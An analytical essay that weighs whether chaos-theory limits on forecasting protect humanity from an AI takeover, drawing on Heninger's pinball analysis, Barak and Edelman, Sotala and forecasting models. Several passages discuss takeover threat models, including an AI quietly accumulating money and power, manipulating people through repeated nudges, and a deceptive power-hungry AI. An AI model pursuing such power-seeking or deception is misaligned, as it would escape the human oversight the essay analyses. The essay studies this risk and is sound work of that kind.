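# Whether limits on prediction that bind humans and AI alike leave an AI's relative advantage intact

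## The objection from chaos

A takeover scenario describes how one or more AI systems could take control of the world from humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known version in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave a starker one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The usual story starts with a system far more intelligent than any person, whose goals conflict with human ones. As the cyberneticist Heylighen (2026) summarises it in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the system comes to treat people as obstacles and eliminates them. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, from the research group AI Impacts, also describes a slow version, in which superhuman systems gather power and resources more easily than people do until the systems effectively control the future.

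Such a system would need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to take control of the world against all opposition. How large a lead that takes depends on the circumstances. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The standard is also demanding enough that an AI could cause a catastrophe without meeting it, for example by wrecking civilisation and perishing with it.

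These scenarios have been doubted for several reasons. Heylighen, for example, argues that today's language models have no drive to survive or dominate. The objection from chaos applies even if an AI has that drive. Taking over the world requires a plan, and a plan requires forecasts of what people, institutions and physical systems will do. If such forecasts fail after a short time for any forecaster, extra intelligence helps less than the scenarios assume.

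AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) illustrates the objection with an extreme case in which an AI confined to a computer makes a remark to its operator. The remark slightly changes the operator's tone of voice in the next conversation, and a chain of consequences too complicated for any human to follow ends with factories building lethal nanomachines. No intelligence could plan this, because the chain would at some point depend on a system whose behavior can't be predicted. AI Impacts adds that few people's worries about AI depend on a scenario like this. Refuting it therefore does little to answer those worries unless the objection also applies to more ordinary plans.

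### How small errors grow

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every body. For such a mind, he wrote, nothing would be uncertain. Chaos theory explains why a mind with slightly imperfect knowledge would fall far short of this. In a chaotic system, errors grow exponentially. An error that doubles every hour is about a thousand times larger after ten hours and a million times larger after twenty. Even if the system follows exact laws with no randomness and the forecaster knows those laws perfectly, the forecast eventually fails because nobody can measure the starting point perfectly.

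Each chaotic system therefore has a forecast horizon, the time beyond which a forecast does no better than the system's long-run averages. Past the horizon for weather, a detailed simulation of the atmosphere predicts a given day's weather no better than the historical record for that date. Ganguly (2025) states in *Dual Computational Horizons* that any agent that runs on algorithms and observes a chaotic system with finite precision faces a finite horizon.

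In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, reduces the pinball table to three round disks arranged in a triangle. The ball rolls without friction on a flat surface and loses no speed when it bounces. The player wants to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between any two is 5 centimetres.

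Imagine two balls that travel towards a disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is round, they strike it at slightly different points, where its surface faces in slightly different directions. The difference in direction is at least d/R. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so the bounce doubles the difference, and the two paths now spread apart at an angle of at least 2d/R. The balls then travel at least the distance L before they meet another disk. By that time the gap between them has become at least

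(2L/R) × d = 5d.

Every bounce multiplies the gap by at least five, so after N bounces it is at least 5ᴺ × d.

If the initial error is the width of an atom, a ten-billionth of a metre, it grows to about 0.04 millimetres after 8 bounces, which is still too small to matter. After 12 bounces it has grown 244 million times, to 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits the next disk in the centre, the other misses it. More thought does not help, since the geometry is simple enough to do with a ruler and compass. Better equipment helps only up to a point. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, measuring the ball's position more precisely than an atom's width makes its velocity less certain, and the forecast fails after about as many bounces as before. Heninger also finds that the uncertainty spreads at the same rate in a fully quantum-mechanical treatment.

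By the same arithmetic, an aiming error of a tenth of a millimetre grows past the radius of a disk at the fourth bounce. Twelve bounces is the limit for everyone, but a player with ordinary equipment loses track of the ball after three or four, so better instruments could extend prediction anywhere in between. Heninger accepts that a superintelligence with sharper cameras and finer machining might well out-predict people at 8 bounces. Each extra bounce, however, requires a fivefold improvement in precision.

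### Which uncertainty is removable

Forecasters therefore face two kinds of uncertainty. Better instruments, theories or computers can remove some of it. The rest is irreducible error, which remains for even the most capable forecaster because the outcome itself is partly random. In practice it is hard to tell the two apart, and error that seems irreducible to one observer may be removable for another. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, gave the example of a coin toss. The result looks like pure chance to a person, but a robot that watches the coin through a high-speed camera may be able to work out how it will land.

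Weather forecasting shows how uncertain the boundary can be even after decades of study. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) puts the limit at about ten days. The conventional figure is two weeks, which *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces to a 1966 report in which errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Vonich and Hakim tested the two-week limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. They repeatedly adjusted the standard estimate of the atmosphere's state on a given day until the model's forecast matched the weather that followed. Across 732 starting times in 2020, the adjustments reduced the ten-day forecast error by 86% on average. In 61 forecasts computed with higher numerical precision, some skill lasted for 33 days.

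The method does not yet produce better forecasts, because it needs to know the outcome in advance. Whether anyone could find such starting states in real time is an open question. Some of the improvement also comes from cancelling out GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to a different model, the error fell by at most 21%. Still, the result makes it hard to treat the two-week limit as a law of nature, because some starting states give useful forecasts well beyond two weeks, at least for large-scale weather in this model.

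The objection from chaos usually assumes that an AI and its human opponents can forecast about equally far ahead. The pinball calculation supports a limit on forecasting that applies to both, but it does not show that both are already close to that limit.

### Low ceilings and headroom

Heninger and his co-author Aysja Johnson used the physics to make a claim about intelligence. By "superintelligence" they mean a mind with as much computing power and memory as one likes, limited only by the laws of physics. If this mind cannot do something, no lesser mind can. They ask how much headroom there is above human ability, meaning the gap between present human performance at a task and the best performance possible.

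A task can have little headroom because it is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or because its ceiling is so low that even a superintelligence would do it badly, like predicting a pinball many bounces ahead. Chess lies between these extremes, because it is hard for people but machines have played it better than the best human since 1997. AI Impacts connects headroom to the risk of AI takeover. People would be in serious trouble against a superintelligence if they are far below the ceiling on the skills that matter, but they would not be at much of a disadvantage if, perhaps with help from narrow AI tools, they are close to it on many of those skills.

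Heninger and Johnson claim that there are low ceilings on prediction in some areas people care about, and that the human brain is the one most relevant to takeover. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects the evidence. In one set of experiments, researchers flashed a light at the retinas of salamander larvae and humans. Below nine flashes a second, the nerve cells responded to every flash in the same way. Above nine, the response repeated only every second flash, above twelve only every fourth, and above fifteen it became chaotic. Whole-brain recordings during an epileptic seizure are also clearly chaotic, with uncertainty doubling in half a second or less. Specialists disagree about whether recordings of normal brain activity show chaos or noise. AI Impacts concludes that both chaotic and orderly behaviour can occur at every scale, from single cells to societies.

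Heninger and Johnson infer from this that a superintelligence might find people harder to manipulate than many assume. It could not, for example, run an accurate copy of someone's brain to find out which sentence would persuade them. That seems right, but persuasion rarely works that way. As one reader objected in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, plenty of people already manipulate others very well without superhuman abilities. AI Impacts suggests checking how far the most effective human brainwashing goes, but acknowledges that it has not done this.

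Heninger and Johnson also concede that a chaotic system's statistics may be predictable even when nobody can predict what the system will do next. Someone with London's rainfall records can estimate how many wet days next November will have, but not which days they will be. A superintelligence might be better at this than people are. In some systems, though, the statistics themselves drift unpredictably or depend on how the system started. Heninger and Johnson also say that many tasks undoubtedly leave ample room to improve on human performance. AI Impacts goes further and doubts the conclusion of two other sceptics, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, that people with narrow AI tools could compete effectively with a superintelligence.

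Pinball is an awkward example for the objection because, as Heninger notes, professional players avoid the chaotic parts of the table. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, and repeat. A LessWrong commenter replied that the best players can keep this up for days, until they get too tired to continue. If so, the 12-bounce limit restricts how far ahead anyone can predict the ball, but we can infer very little from it about the highest possible score. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly argues that theoretical limits bind a superintelligence too, but that approximate methods often perform so well that the limits hardly matter. For example, a player can be strong at chess without playing perfectly.

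So the objection needs another premise besides chaos, and *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence*, a reply on LessWrong, identifies it: people have already found most of the regularities worth finding. Chaos limits human planners as much as artificial ones, yet humans have achieved a great deal by finding and exploiting the regular parts of the world. A sceptic has to show that few useful regularities remain before concluding that an AI could not do much better. Nobody has shown this, and it would be surprising if scientific progress were about to run out.

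### An earlier answer

The dispute predates Heninger and Johnson. In 2016 the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued that uncertainty builds up the further ahead one looks, until the future becomes "too misty to compute" and more computing power no longer helps. Kaj Sotala addressed this argument in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, published in *Physica Scripta*. He agrees that the limits are real and that they probably apply to human societies as well as to the weather, but he denies that the existence of a limit shows that humans are near it.

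Sotala's main evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a contest in which volunteers estimated the probability of world events. The best of them, the "superforecasters", predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days away. Most had no special expertise in the subjects of the questions. Sotala thinks an AI could do better still, since it could follow several lines of inquiry at once and build much larger models than people can hold in their heads. Human mental simulations typically include about three causal factors. His claim about AI is an extrapolation, because the contest is good evidence that the average forecaster is well below the limit of possible accuracy but doesn't show how far below it the superforecasters are. Sotala also notes that accuracy on political questions falls towards chance at three to five years.

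Sotala also observes, following the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, that an activity can be very uncertain and still reward skill. In poker and warfare, their examples, the best move may lose on any given occasion but reliably improves the odds. Sotala expected AI to improve substantially on human intelligence despite the limits. The 2016 preprint of his paper held that AI systems might become dominant actors within days or weeks. The published, peer-reviewed version says only that AI might gain significant real-world capabilities in a relatively short time, and that nobody can rule this out.

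Sotala and the sceptics therefore agree that there are things no mind can foresee. They disagree about whether this limit protects anyone from an AI when it applies to the AI's opponents as well.

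## Absolute foresight or relative superiority

In its simplest form, the sceptic's argument runs as follows.

1. Every agent, however intelligent, can forecast events only up to some limit.
2. A plan to take over the world depends on forecasts that reach past that limit.
3. Therefore no agent can plan a takeover.

The usual reply is also short.

1. The limit applies to the AI's human opponents as well as to the AI.
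2. The difference between the competitors decides a contest, however well or badly both of them perform.
3. Therefore the limit by itself protects nobody.

As it stands, the reply does not refute the argument. If a takeover depended on forecasts that nobody can make, an AI would fail even against opponents who forecast much worse than it does. Similarly, a prize for naming next year's winning lottery numbers will probably go unclaimed, even if one entrant is a much better forecaster than the rest. The reply succeeds only if an AI could take over without forecasting beyond the limit, so the dispute depends mostly on whether takeover plans need such long forecasts.

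### How far ahead a plan must reach

The sceptic can point to how much an AI takeover would require. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, suggest that it might involve founding many companies to raise money, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories without anyone noticing. Companies and campaigns depend on the choices of millions of people over years, so nobody could plan every step in advance.

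People rarely script long projects in advance. They act, look at the result and adjust, so they only need to forecast as far as the next adjustment. AI Impacts gives the weather as an example. Nobody can predict it a month ahead, but people can partly control it, for instance by seeding clouds, if they adjust what they do every day as new uncertainty builds up. Some chaotic systems can be controlled with hardly any forecasting. A double pendulum, in which one rod swings from the end of another, moves chaotically when left alone, but shaking it fast enough holds it upright.

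In the LessWrong discussion of Heninger and Johnson's post, one commenter noted that a chaotic system stops doing what you want once you lose contact with it. An AI that steers such a system instead of predicting it must therefore keep interfering, which gives its opponents more chances to notice. If an AI could manipulate someone only through constant small nudges, that person might clear their head by going on a nature retreat. Opponents can also cancel a small disturbance by reacting before it grows, and they can make some of their decisions unpredictable to the AI by basing them on random numbers.

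A planner can also put off choosing a plan. In the LessWrong discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay, one reader argued that an AI that cannot tell which takeover plan would work has good reason to gather money and power first, since these help with almost any plan. This need not raise suspicion, because an AI with harmless long-term goals would have reason to do the same. The reader thought even below-human planning ability might be enough. One of the authors asked why an AI would be more likely to succeed this way than ambitious people with good AI tools, and the reader answered that such people plausibly could succeed too. The exchange did not settle how often rivals would stop either of them. Still, the example shows that a takeover attempt can begin without a forecast of how it will end.

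### What the argument would prove about people

A reply on LessWrong made the more general objection that the argument from chaos "proves too much". Every step still holds if you replace "AI" with "human". People live in the same chaotic world, yet they have landed on the Moon and learned to survive in Antarctica. Either those projects did not need forecasts past the limit, or people found a way around it. An AI could presumably do the same.

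The sceptic can narrow the claim to takeovers. No person or state has ever controlled the whole world, so there is no historical counterexample. But would-be conquerors may have failed because rivals of similar ability stopped them, which has little to do with forecasting. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post made this point about individuals, whose power over others is often limited because people of similar intelligence would resist. If that is the main reason, we can learn little from their failures about an agent with no near equals.

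AI Impacts considers a version of the objection to its own claims about the brain, asking how people can predict one another at all if brains are chaotic. Part of its answer is that people use their own brains as models. To guess how a friend will take bad news, a person imagines receiving it, and the guess is often good because the two brains have a similar structure. AI Impacts suspects that this may work better than simulating every neuron for predictions more than about a second ahead. People might then have an advantage over a very differently built AI when they predict each other, though it is unclear how large, since an AI could learn similar rules of thumb from records of human behaviour.

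### Beating humans instead of physics

A reader of Heninger's pinball post replied that an AI only needs to outperform humans, not overcome the limits physics places on prediction. A player as skilled as the best human, but never tired, distracted or ill, would win just about every competition. A precise internal clock for timing the flippers would help further, though even with these advantages the player could not predict the ball's thirteenth bounce.

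Another participant in the same discussion pointed out that skill is only one of the differences that decide a contest. Even an unlimited intelligence that can only make legal moves in the board game Go will lose to an average player who starts with enough extra stones. The pinball reader accepted that this might be true but replied that people who aren't worried about AI are trying to give it as many stones as they can. The two points are compatible. Humans start with the factories, armies and power stations, and how long these protect them depends on how much of them they hand over to AI.

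In *there is no hard takeoff*, the programmer George Hotz (writing as geohot, 2023) asks why an AI that predicts share prices could not simply buy up the economy. He answers that hedge funds already try this, and most of the people who run them are not billionaires. A market forecaster has to predict rival traders and their computers, whereas a Go program has to model its opponent's moves but the opponent's computer is not part of the game. Hotz concludes that the strategy dominates only for someone with more computing power than the whole market. AI Impacts likewise suggests treating markets as "anti-inductive", because traders look for patterns and tend to make them disappear by responding to them.

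Hotz's condition seems too strict for making a profit, since a trader can earn money from one regularity that others have missed. The condition is more plausible for domination, because an AI that tried to take over the world would face everyone willing to resist it, so the relevant comparison is between the AI and all of them together.

### When better prediction helps

The value of the reply depends on the task. When both sides already perform as well as possible, as in noughts and crosses or predicting a pinball's path past the twelfth bounce, a cleverer player gains nothing. If all the planning in a takeover were like this, the sceptic would be right that superior forecasting gives an AI no advantage.

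Where humans perform far below the best possible level, as in chess, a better player can beat them consistently. Whether forecasting world events is more like chess or late-stage pinball is an empirical question, and contests between AI and human forecasters provide some of the evidence.

Other outcomes hardly depend on prediction. AI Impacts accepts that an AI could beat people at pinball by reacting faster, without forecasting the ball any further ahead. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post imagined an AI equivalent to ten trillion unusually able and conscientious people who think at a hundred times human speed, work together and control trillions of robot bodies around the world. The commenter argued that humanity would be hopelessly outmatched even if none of them could see further ahead than a clever person can today.

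To argue that the limit on prediction matters in a contest, the sceptic has to show that the decisive tasks depend on prediction and that the human side is already close to the limit on them.

### Barak and Edelman's version

Barak and Edelman try to show this, and theirs is the strongest version of the sceptical case because it accepts the usual reply, that relative ability is what counts. They grant that an AI may one day far outperform all of today's humans across many fields and may be able to carry out plans lasting years. But they dispute that it would be much better than its opponents at long-term strategy. In a note on LessWrong, they add that the essay fits Barak's views more closely than Edelman's.

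Their argument depends on a distinction between short-term and long-term goals. A short-term goal leads to a product that others can judge on its merits, such as a bridge design, a piece of software or a choice of shares to hold for a week. A long-term goal, such as maximising a company's value over ten years, needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out. Long-term goals in this sense also involve more complexity and more people.

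Barak and Edelman claim that processing more information helps less as the forecast horizon lengthens. Errors grow with time until even the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb, which takes only modest skill to apply. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to concentrate on a "Goldilocks zone" between questions that rules of thumb can settle and questions that nobody can answer. AI would be most useful in that middle range. An AI engineer might easily outclass a human engineer who has no AI tools, while an AI chief executive would have a much smaller advantage, if any, over a human one.

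Humans will have AI systems of their own, so Barak and Edelman also compare an AI that pursues long-term goals with humans assisted by short-term AI. They imagine two firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. An adviser in the first firm might propose selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human could follow the reasoning and check the result. To win decisively, the all-AI firm would need strategies that have no explanation a human could follow. Barak and Edelman compare these to a queen sacrifice in chess that only an enormous tree of moves and countermoves can justify. They see little or no evidence that such strategies work in the real world, where an unpredictable event can upset any branch of the tree.

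It follows, in their view, that humans would lose control only if AIs with long-term goals were the only powerful AIs in several key domains, leaving anyone who relied on short-term AI at a severe disadvantage. They give further reasons to doubt that this would happen. Engineers might be able to extract useful short-term components from a long-term system, and checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so a less capable human could verify a more capable machine's work.

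They also expected long-term systems to be hard to train by trial and error. If each action has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, a system rewarded only after 100 actions will reach the reward about 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰). This obstacle has proved smaller than it looked in 2022.

### The Swedish data

To support the claim about falling returns, Barak and Edelman use the average scores of men in different occupations on the Swedish army's entrance tests. The scores come from *Who Becomes A Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), which used records for Sweden's entire population to study who enters politics there.

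| Occupation | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
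| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 |

The politicians and chief executives make the longest-term decisions and earn the most, but they score lower than the professionals. Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average. They acknowledge that companies might do better with cleverer chief executives. But given how much chief executives earn, they doubt that companies would all pass up such an easy improvement.

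The table does not fit this reading very well. Among chief executives, the average score rises with the size of the firm, and those who run the largest firms score almost the same as lawyers and political scientists. Running a large firm presumably involves more people and more distant consequences, so on Barak and Edelman's account extra intelligence should matter less there. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter cited another study of the same Swedish data, in which chief executives' cognitive scores rose with their firms' assets and their own pay, though the effect was not very large.

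AI Impacts offers another explanation for leaders' lower scores. If a job demands both charisma and intelligence, employers and voters have to trade one against the other. If the two traits are unrelated, only one person in a million is in the top 0.1% for both, so a company that insists on outstanding charisma will usually have to settle for less exceptional intelligence. Leaders' average scores would then be moderate even if more intelligence always made a leader better. An earlier draft by Dal Bó and colleagues (2016) fits this explanation, since it found Swedish politicians to be "significantly smarter and better leaders" than the population.

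The data also cover only the human range, so they cannot show what would happen with an intelligence far outside it. In the discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay, Edelman agreed that the evidence from chief executives might be the essay's weakest point, and said that good evidence on intelligence and long-term planning is very hard to find.

### A smaller gap is still a gap

AI Impacts thinks Barak and Edelman have noticed a real effect but describe it wrongly. The benefit of extra intelligence falls as the horizon lengthens, but the skill needed for the best possible performance does not necessarily fall, because good rules of thumb for a chaotic system are hard to find and hard to use well.

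Suppose two forecasters answer yes-or-no questions, with scores invented for illustration. About tomorrow, the better one is right 99% of the time and the weaker one 98%. About next month, they score 80% and 65%, and about the next decade, 53% and 51%. The better forecaster has an advantage at every range, but it is largest for next month. AI Impacts concludes that the argument gives reason to expect a smaller gap in skill than one might have thought, but that it does not show the gap is close to zero.

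In her comments on Barak and Edelman's essay, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy questioned its use of chaos theory. She argued that weather varies within a fixed range, so long-run forecasts of it approach the average. Wealth and technology, however, have kept growing for a long time without settling down to an average, which leaves room for long-term planning. Barak replied that a simple baseline captures the predictable part of such trends and that the rest is noise. Kosoy asked for a more rigorous argument and added that faster processes steer slower ones, so a planner can start from the slow processes and work back to the fast ones. Barak's answer explains how someone might forecast growth without great intelligence, but an AI seeking power would be trying to increase its own share of that growth, and a simple baseline does not show how to do that.

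One commenter also challenged the assumption that human leaders can keep up by using AI tools. The commenter estimated that Jeff Bezos could read about a thousand pages of company reports in a day, while an AI running Amazon could take in tens of millions of times more. If that information is useful for top-level decisions, a human chief executive is a bottleneck. If short-term AI systems do all the useful analysis and their results determine the strategy, the human is superfluous, and the firm has in effect built a long-term planner out of short-term systems. Barak and Edelman themselves mention an uncomfortable precedent from chess. Teams of humans and programs regularly beat programs playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s, but no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since the program AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the humans no longer contributed anything.

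Their remarks on persuasion have a similar problem. They doubt that intelligence would help an AI much in manipulating people because, they say, it helps a person little in taking a bone from a dog. A reader replied that people are clearly better at this than another dog would be, since they can distract the dog or offer it something it prefers. The person falls well short of perfect persuasion, but the relevant comparison is with rival persuaders.

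Barak's best answer, given later in the discussion, was that a deceptive, power-hungry AI that plans no better than people do would be one more such actor among many. Societies have ways of restraining ambitious people and hostile states, and these might work on the AI too. This seems right if the AI's overall advantage is modest. Whether the restraints would work depends on whether defenders with AI tools can keep pace, so the limits on prediction alone can't settle the question.

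### Steps with an opponent and steps with a fixed standard

To say that an AI only has to beat humans is to assume that it has opponents. It does in some steps of a takeover, such as winning more votes than the other candidates or staying ahead of the police. Being better than the opponents is enough in these steps, because each step becomes easier if the opponents perform badly.

Other steps have a fixed standard. A designer can be cleverer than every other designer and still fail to build a machine that works. Barak and Edelman's examples of what a takeover might involve include both kinds of step. Companies and political campaigns compete with rivals. A secret laboratory competes with whoever is trying to find it, but whatever it produces also has to work.

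Readers of Heninger's post argued over a case like this. One doubted that an AI could use computation alone to design a virus capable of killing everyone, since the work would require many laboratory experiments. Another pointed out that scientists can design an mRNA vaccine in two days, but added that testing, manufacture and approval may take a year or more. The vaccine example partly supports both sides, because a design can come quickly from thought, but finding out whether it works takes time and equipment.

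Chaos is often a minor obstacle to steps that must meet a fixed standard, because engineers choose designs that behave predictably and test them before relying on them. Barak and Edelman count such work among the short-term goals, at which they expect AI to excel. Steps that cannot be rehearsed are harder, such as using a weapon that has to work everywhere on the first attempt, and an AI that is better than humans at them could still fail.

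A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two kinds of step combine. Suppose a plan has three steps with an opponent and two with a fixed standard. All five have to succeed, and their chances are independent. If the AI has an 80% chance at each contested step and a 50% chance at each of the others, the plan succeeds about 13% of the time:

0.8³ × 0.5² = 0.128.

If the AI becomes good enough to beat its opponents at each contested step 95% of the time, the figure rises to about 21%. Even if it always beat them, the figure would rise only to 25%, because the AI would still have to get two difficult things to work.

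More attempts would raise that ceiling. If the AI gets three independent tries at each of the two steps with a fixed standard, its chance of passing both rises from 25% to about 77%. But failed attempts use up materials and may attract attention. Opponents who notice a failure can try to prevent the next attempt, which makes even a purely technical step partly a contest over how many tries the AI gets.

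## What a better short-range forecast is worth

An AI could forecast better than people by predicting further ahead, or by being more accurate over the range where both have some skill. In a chaotic system, it is hard to predict much further ahead than a well-equipped rival, and a short formula shows why.

Suppose a forecaster starts with an error δ, such as the uncertainty about a pinball's position at launch. The system multiplies errors at a rate λ, which physicists call the Lyapunov exponent, so after a time t the error has grown to δ × e^(λt), where e is about 2.72. Let Δ be the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful. The forecast fails at the time T when the error reaches that size:

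δ × e^(λT) = Δ.

Dividing by δ and taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

If Δ is as large as the system's ordinary variation, T is the forecast horizon.

In the pinball game that Heninger analysed, the error grows about fivefold with every bounce. Measured in bounces, λ is therefore ln 5, or about 1.61. A thousandfold gain in precision makes Δ/δ a thousand times larger, which lengthens T by

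ln(1000) / ln(5) ≈ 4.3 bounces.

A second thousandfold gain in accuracy adds only as many bounces to the forecast as the first. If a player's aim is off by a tenth of a millimetre, the first gain extends the range from about 3.3 bounces to 7.6, and the second extends it to 11.9, close to the limit of 12 set by quantum mechanics.

*Predictability*, a review of the mathematics of forecasting by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, notes that the horizon depends only very weakly on the initial error δ and the tolerated error Δ. It depends mainly on λ, the rate at which errors grow, which is a property of the system that better instruments don't change. AI Impacts estimates that in chaotic networks of neurons, an error typically grows by a factor of e in less than a second. At that rate, recording the neurons a thousand times more precisely would extend a forecast by less than seven seconds.

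Weather forecasts have also gained range slowly, by about four days in four decades. By 2021 a five-day forecast was as accurate as a one-day forecast had been in 1980, according to the American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021).

The formula is exact only while errors are tiny. In the atmosphere, which has motions of many sizes, large errors tend to grow more slowly than small ones. The real horizon can therefore be longer than the formula gives, as *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* explains. But extra precision extends the horizon even less than the formula implies, because the smallest errors grow fastest.

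Turbulence shows how severe this can be. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, use a standard scaling in which the time an eddy takes to turn over is proportional to the square of its velocity. If an error in velocity grows at the pace of eddies of the same strength, an error half as large doubles in a quarter of the time. Suppose, to invent a figure, that the last doubling before the forecast fails takes three days. The doubling before it takes 18 hours, the one before that four and a half hours, and all of them together, however many there are, take

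3 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 4 days.

More precise measurements, however precise, would not extend this forecast past the fourth day. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed in 1969 that some fluids have such a limit, a forecast horizon that "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". It is less clear where such a limit would lie for the real atmosphere, given the 33-day forecasts in Vonich and Hakim's experiment.

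So it is reasonable to assume that an AI and its human opponents have about the same horizon if the humans already measure well. The assumption is weaker if the humans' equipment is crude.

### Accuracy inside the horizon

A forecaster's range grows only with the logarithm of its starting precision, but a more precise forecaster keeps its advantage in accuracy over the range that both can predict. For example, one pinball player might have a starting error of a tenth of a millimetre and another an error a thousand times smaller. Every bounce multiplies both errors by five, so the second player's error stays a thousand times smaller until the first player can no longer predict where the ball is. After three bounces, the first player's error is 12.5 millimetres, more than half the radius of a disk, while the second player's is about a hundredth of a millimetre.

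What this accuracy is worth depends on how often the forecaster can act on it. Imagine an agent that has to pick one of two actions every day for 30 days and scores a point each time it picks the right one. One forecaster is right about the next day 90% of the time, and another 70%. If both can choose afresh each morning, they score on average

30 × 0.9 = 27 and 30 × 0.7 = 21.

Now suppose that both have to write down all 30 choices on the first day. Their forecasts help for the first five days, and to keep things simple they are as accurate on the fifth day as on the first. After that both are guessing and are right half the time. The scores become

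(5 × 0.9) + (25 × 0.5) = 17 and (5 × 0.7) + (25 × 0.5) = 16.

The better forecaster's lead shrinks from six points to one, although neither forecaster has become less accurate. Between these extremes, the lead depends on how many of the 30 days are within five days of the latest revision.

| Days between revisions | Better forecaster | Weaker forecaster | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 27 | 21 | 6 |
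| 10 | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| 15 | 19 | 17 | 2 |
| 30 | 17 | 16 | 1 |

Seeing further ahead helps much less than being able to revise. If the better forecaster had to commit on the first day, seeing six days ahead instead of five would raise its score only from 17 to 17.4. Revising every five days would raise it to 27.

The ability to revise can outweigh accuracy. The weaker forecaster wins by 21 to 17 if only it can revise. If only the better forecaster can revise, it wins by 27 to 16, a much larger lead than it gets from accuracy alone. An AI that forecasts very well but can't revise its plan could therefore lose to people who forecast worse but can revise theirs.

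There is little headroom above the better forecaster, since a perfect one who revised daily would score 30, only three points more.

### When changing course is expensive

The agents in this example can change course without spending time or money, but real changes of plan take both. If they take enough, a planner might need long-range forecasts to avoid large changes later. The economists Millner and Heyen built a model to test this in *Prediction* (2021).

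In the model a decision-maker sets a number X in every period, such as a firm's output or the rate of a tax. One value of X would be ideal for each period's conditions, but the decision-maker does not know it in advance, and it changes over time. Being away from the ideal costs half the square of the distance. Moving X from its previous value costs

½ × α × (change in X)²,

where α measures how expensive adjustment is. Because the change is squared, sudden moves cost disproportionately more than gradual ones. Moving X by four units at once costs 8α, while four moves of one unit cost 2α in total. In the online appendix, Millner and Heyen describe a firm that can meet a small rise in demand with overtime but needs new workers, machines and suppliers for a large one. All of these are cheaper to arrange with plenty of notice, so the assumption favours long-range forecasts.

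In every period the decision-maker also receives a new forecast for each future period. A forecast's precision, the inverse of the variance of its error, depends only on how far ahead it is made. The decision-maker knows that a forecast made ten periods ahead will be followed by one made nine periods ahead, then eight, and so on until the period arrives.

The best policy sets X to a weighted average of its previous value and the expected ideals for the current and all later periods. The weights shrink by a constant factor with each step into the future. If α is 3 and the decision-maker cares 95% as much about each period as about the one before, the factor is about 0.55, and the expected ideal ten periods ahead gets about 0.2% of the weight of the current one. Millner and Heyen regard 3 as a fairly large value of α. In a simplified version of the model, the penalty for adjustment at that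 level keeps the variance of X below a tenth of the variance of the ideal.

To compare short-range and long-range forecasts, they imagined a decision-maker with a fixed total amount of precision to divide among forecasts for different distances ahead. The decision-maker does best by putting most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead. Even when adjustment is very expensive, forecasts more than ten periods ahead get a very small share.

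Later forecasts can correct earlier ones, so an error in today's ten-period forecast does little harm if an accurate two-period forecast will arrive in time. A simpler analysis, which ignores this and values a small improvement in each forecast separately, can favor long-range forecasts instead. There is more uncertainty about the distant future to remove, and an early warning improves every decision made until the event arrives. The decision-maker discounts distant benefits, but if uncertainty grows quickly enough with distance, long-range forecasts are still worth more in this analysis.

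Long-range forecasts matter more as α rises, because reacting late becomes more expensive. If adjustment costs nothing, short-range forecasts can replace them completely. Long-range forecasts also matter more when all the forecasts together add little to what the decision-maker already knows. Millner and Heyen tested a case where the initial knowledge of current conditions was fifty times as precise as the whole forecasting budget. The best allocation then shifted towards longer-range forecasts in some cases, but they consider that ratio unrealistic.

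"Short-range" here is relative to the model's period, which is the time between forecast updates. Four periods might be four days for a daily weather forecast and a year for a quarterly inflation forecast. A planner who gets new information only once a year may still need to forecast several years ahead.

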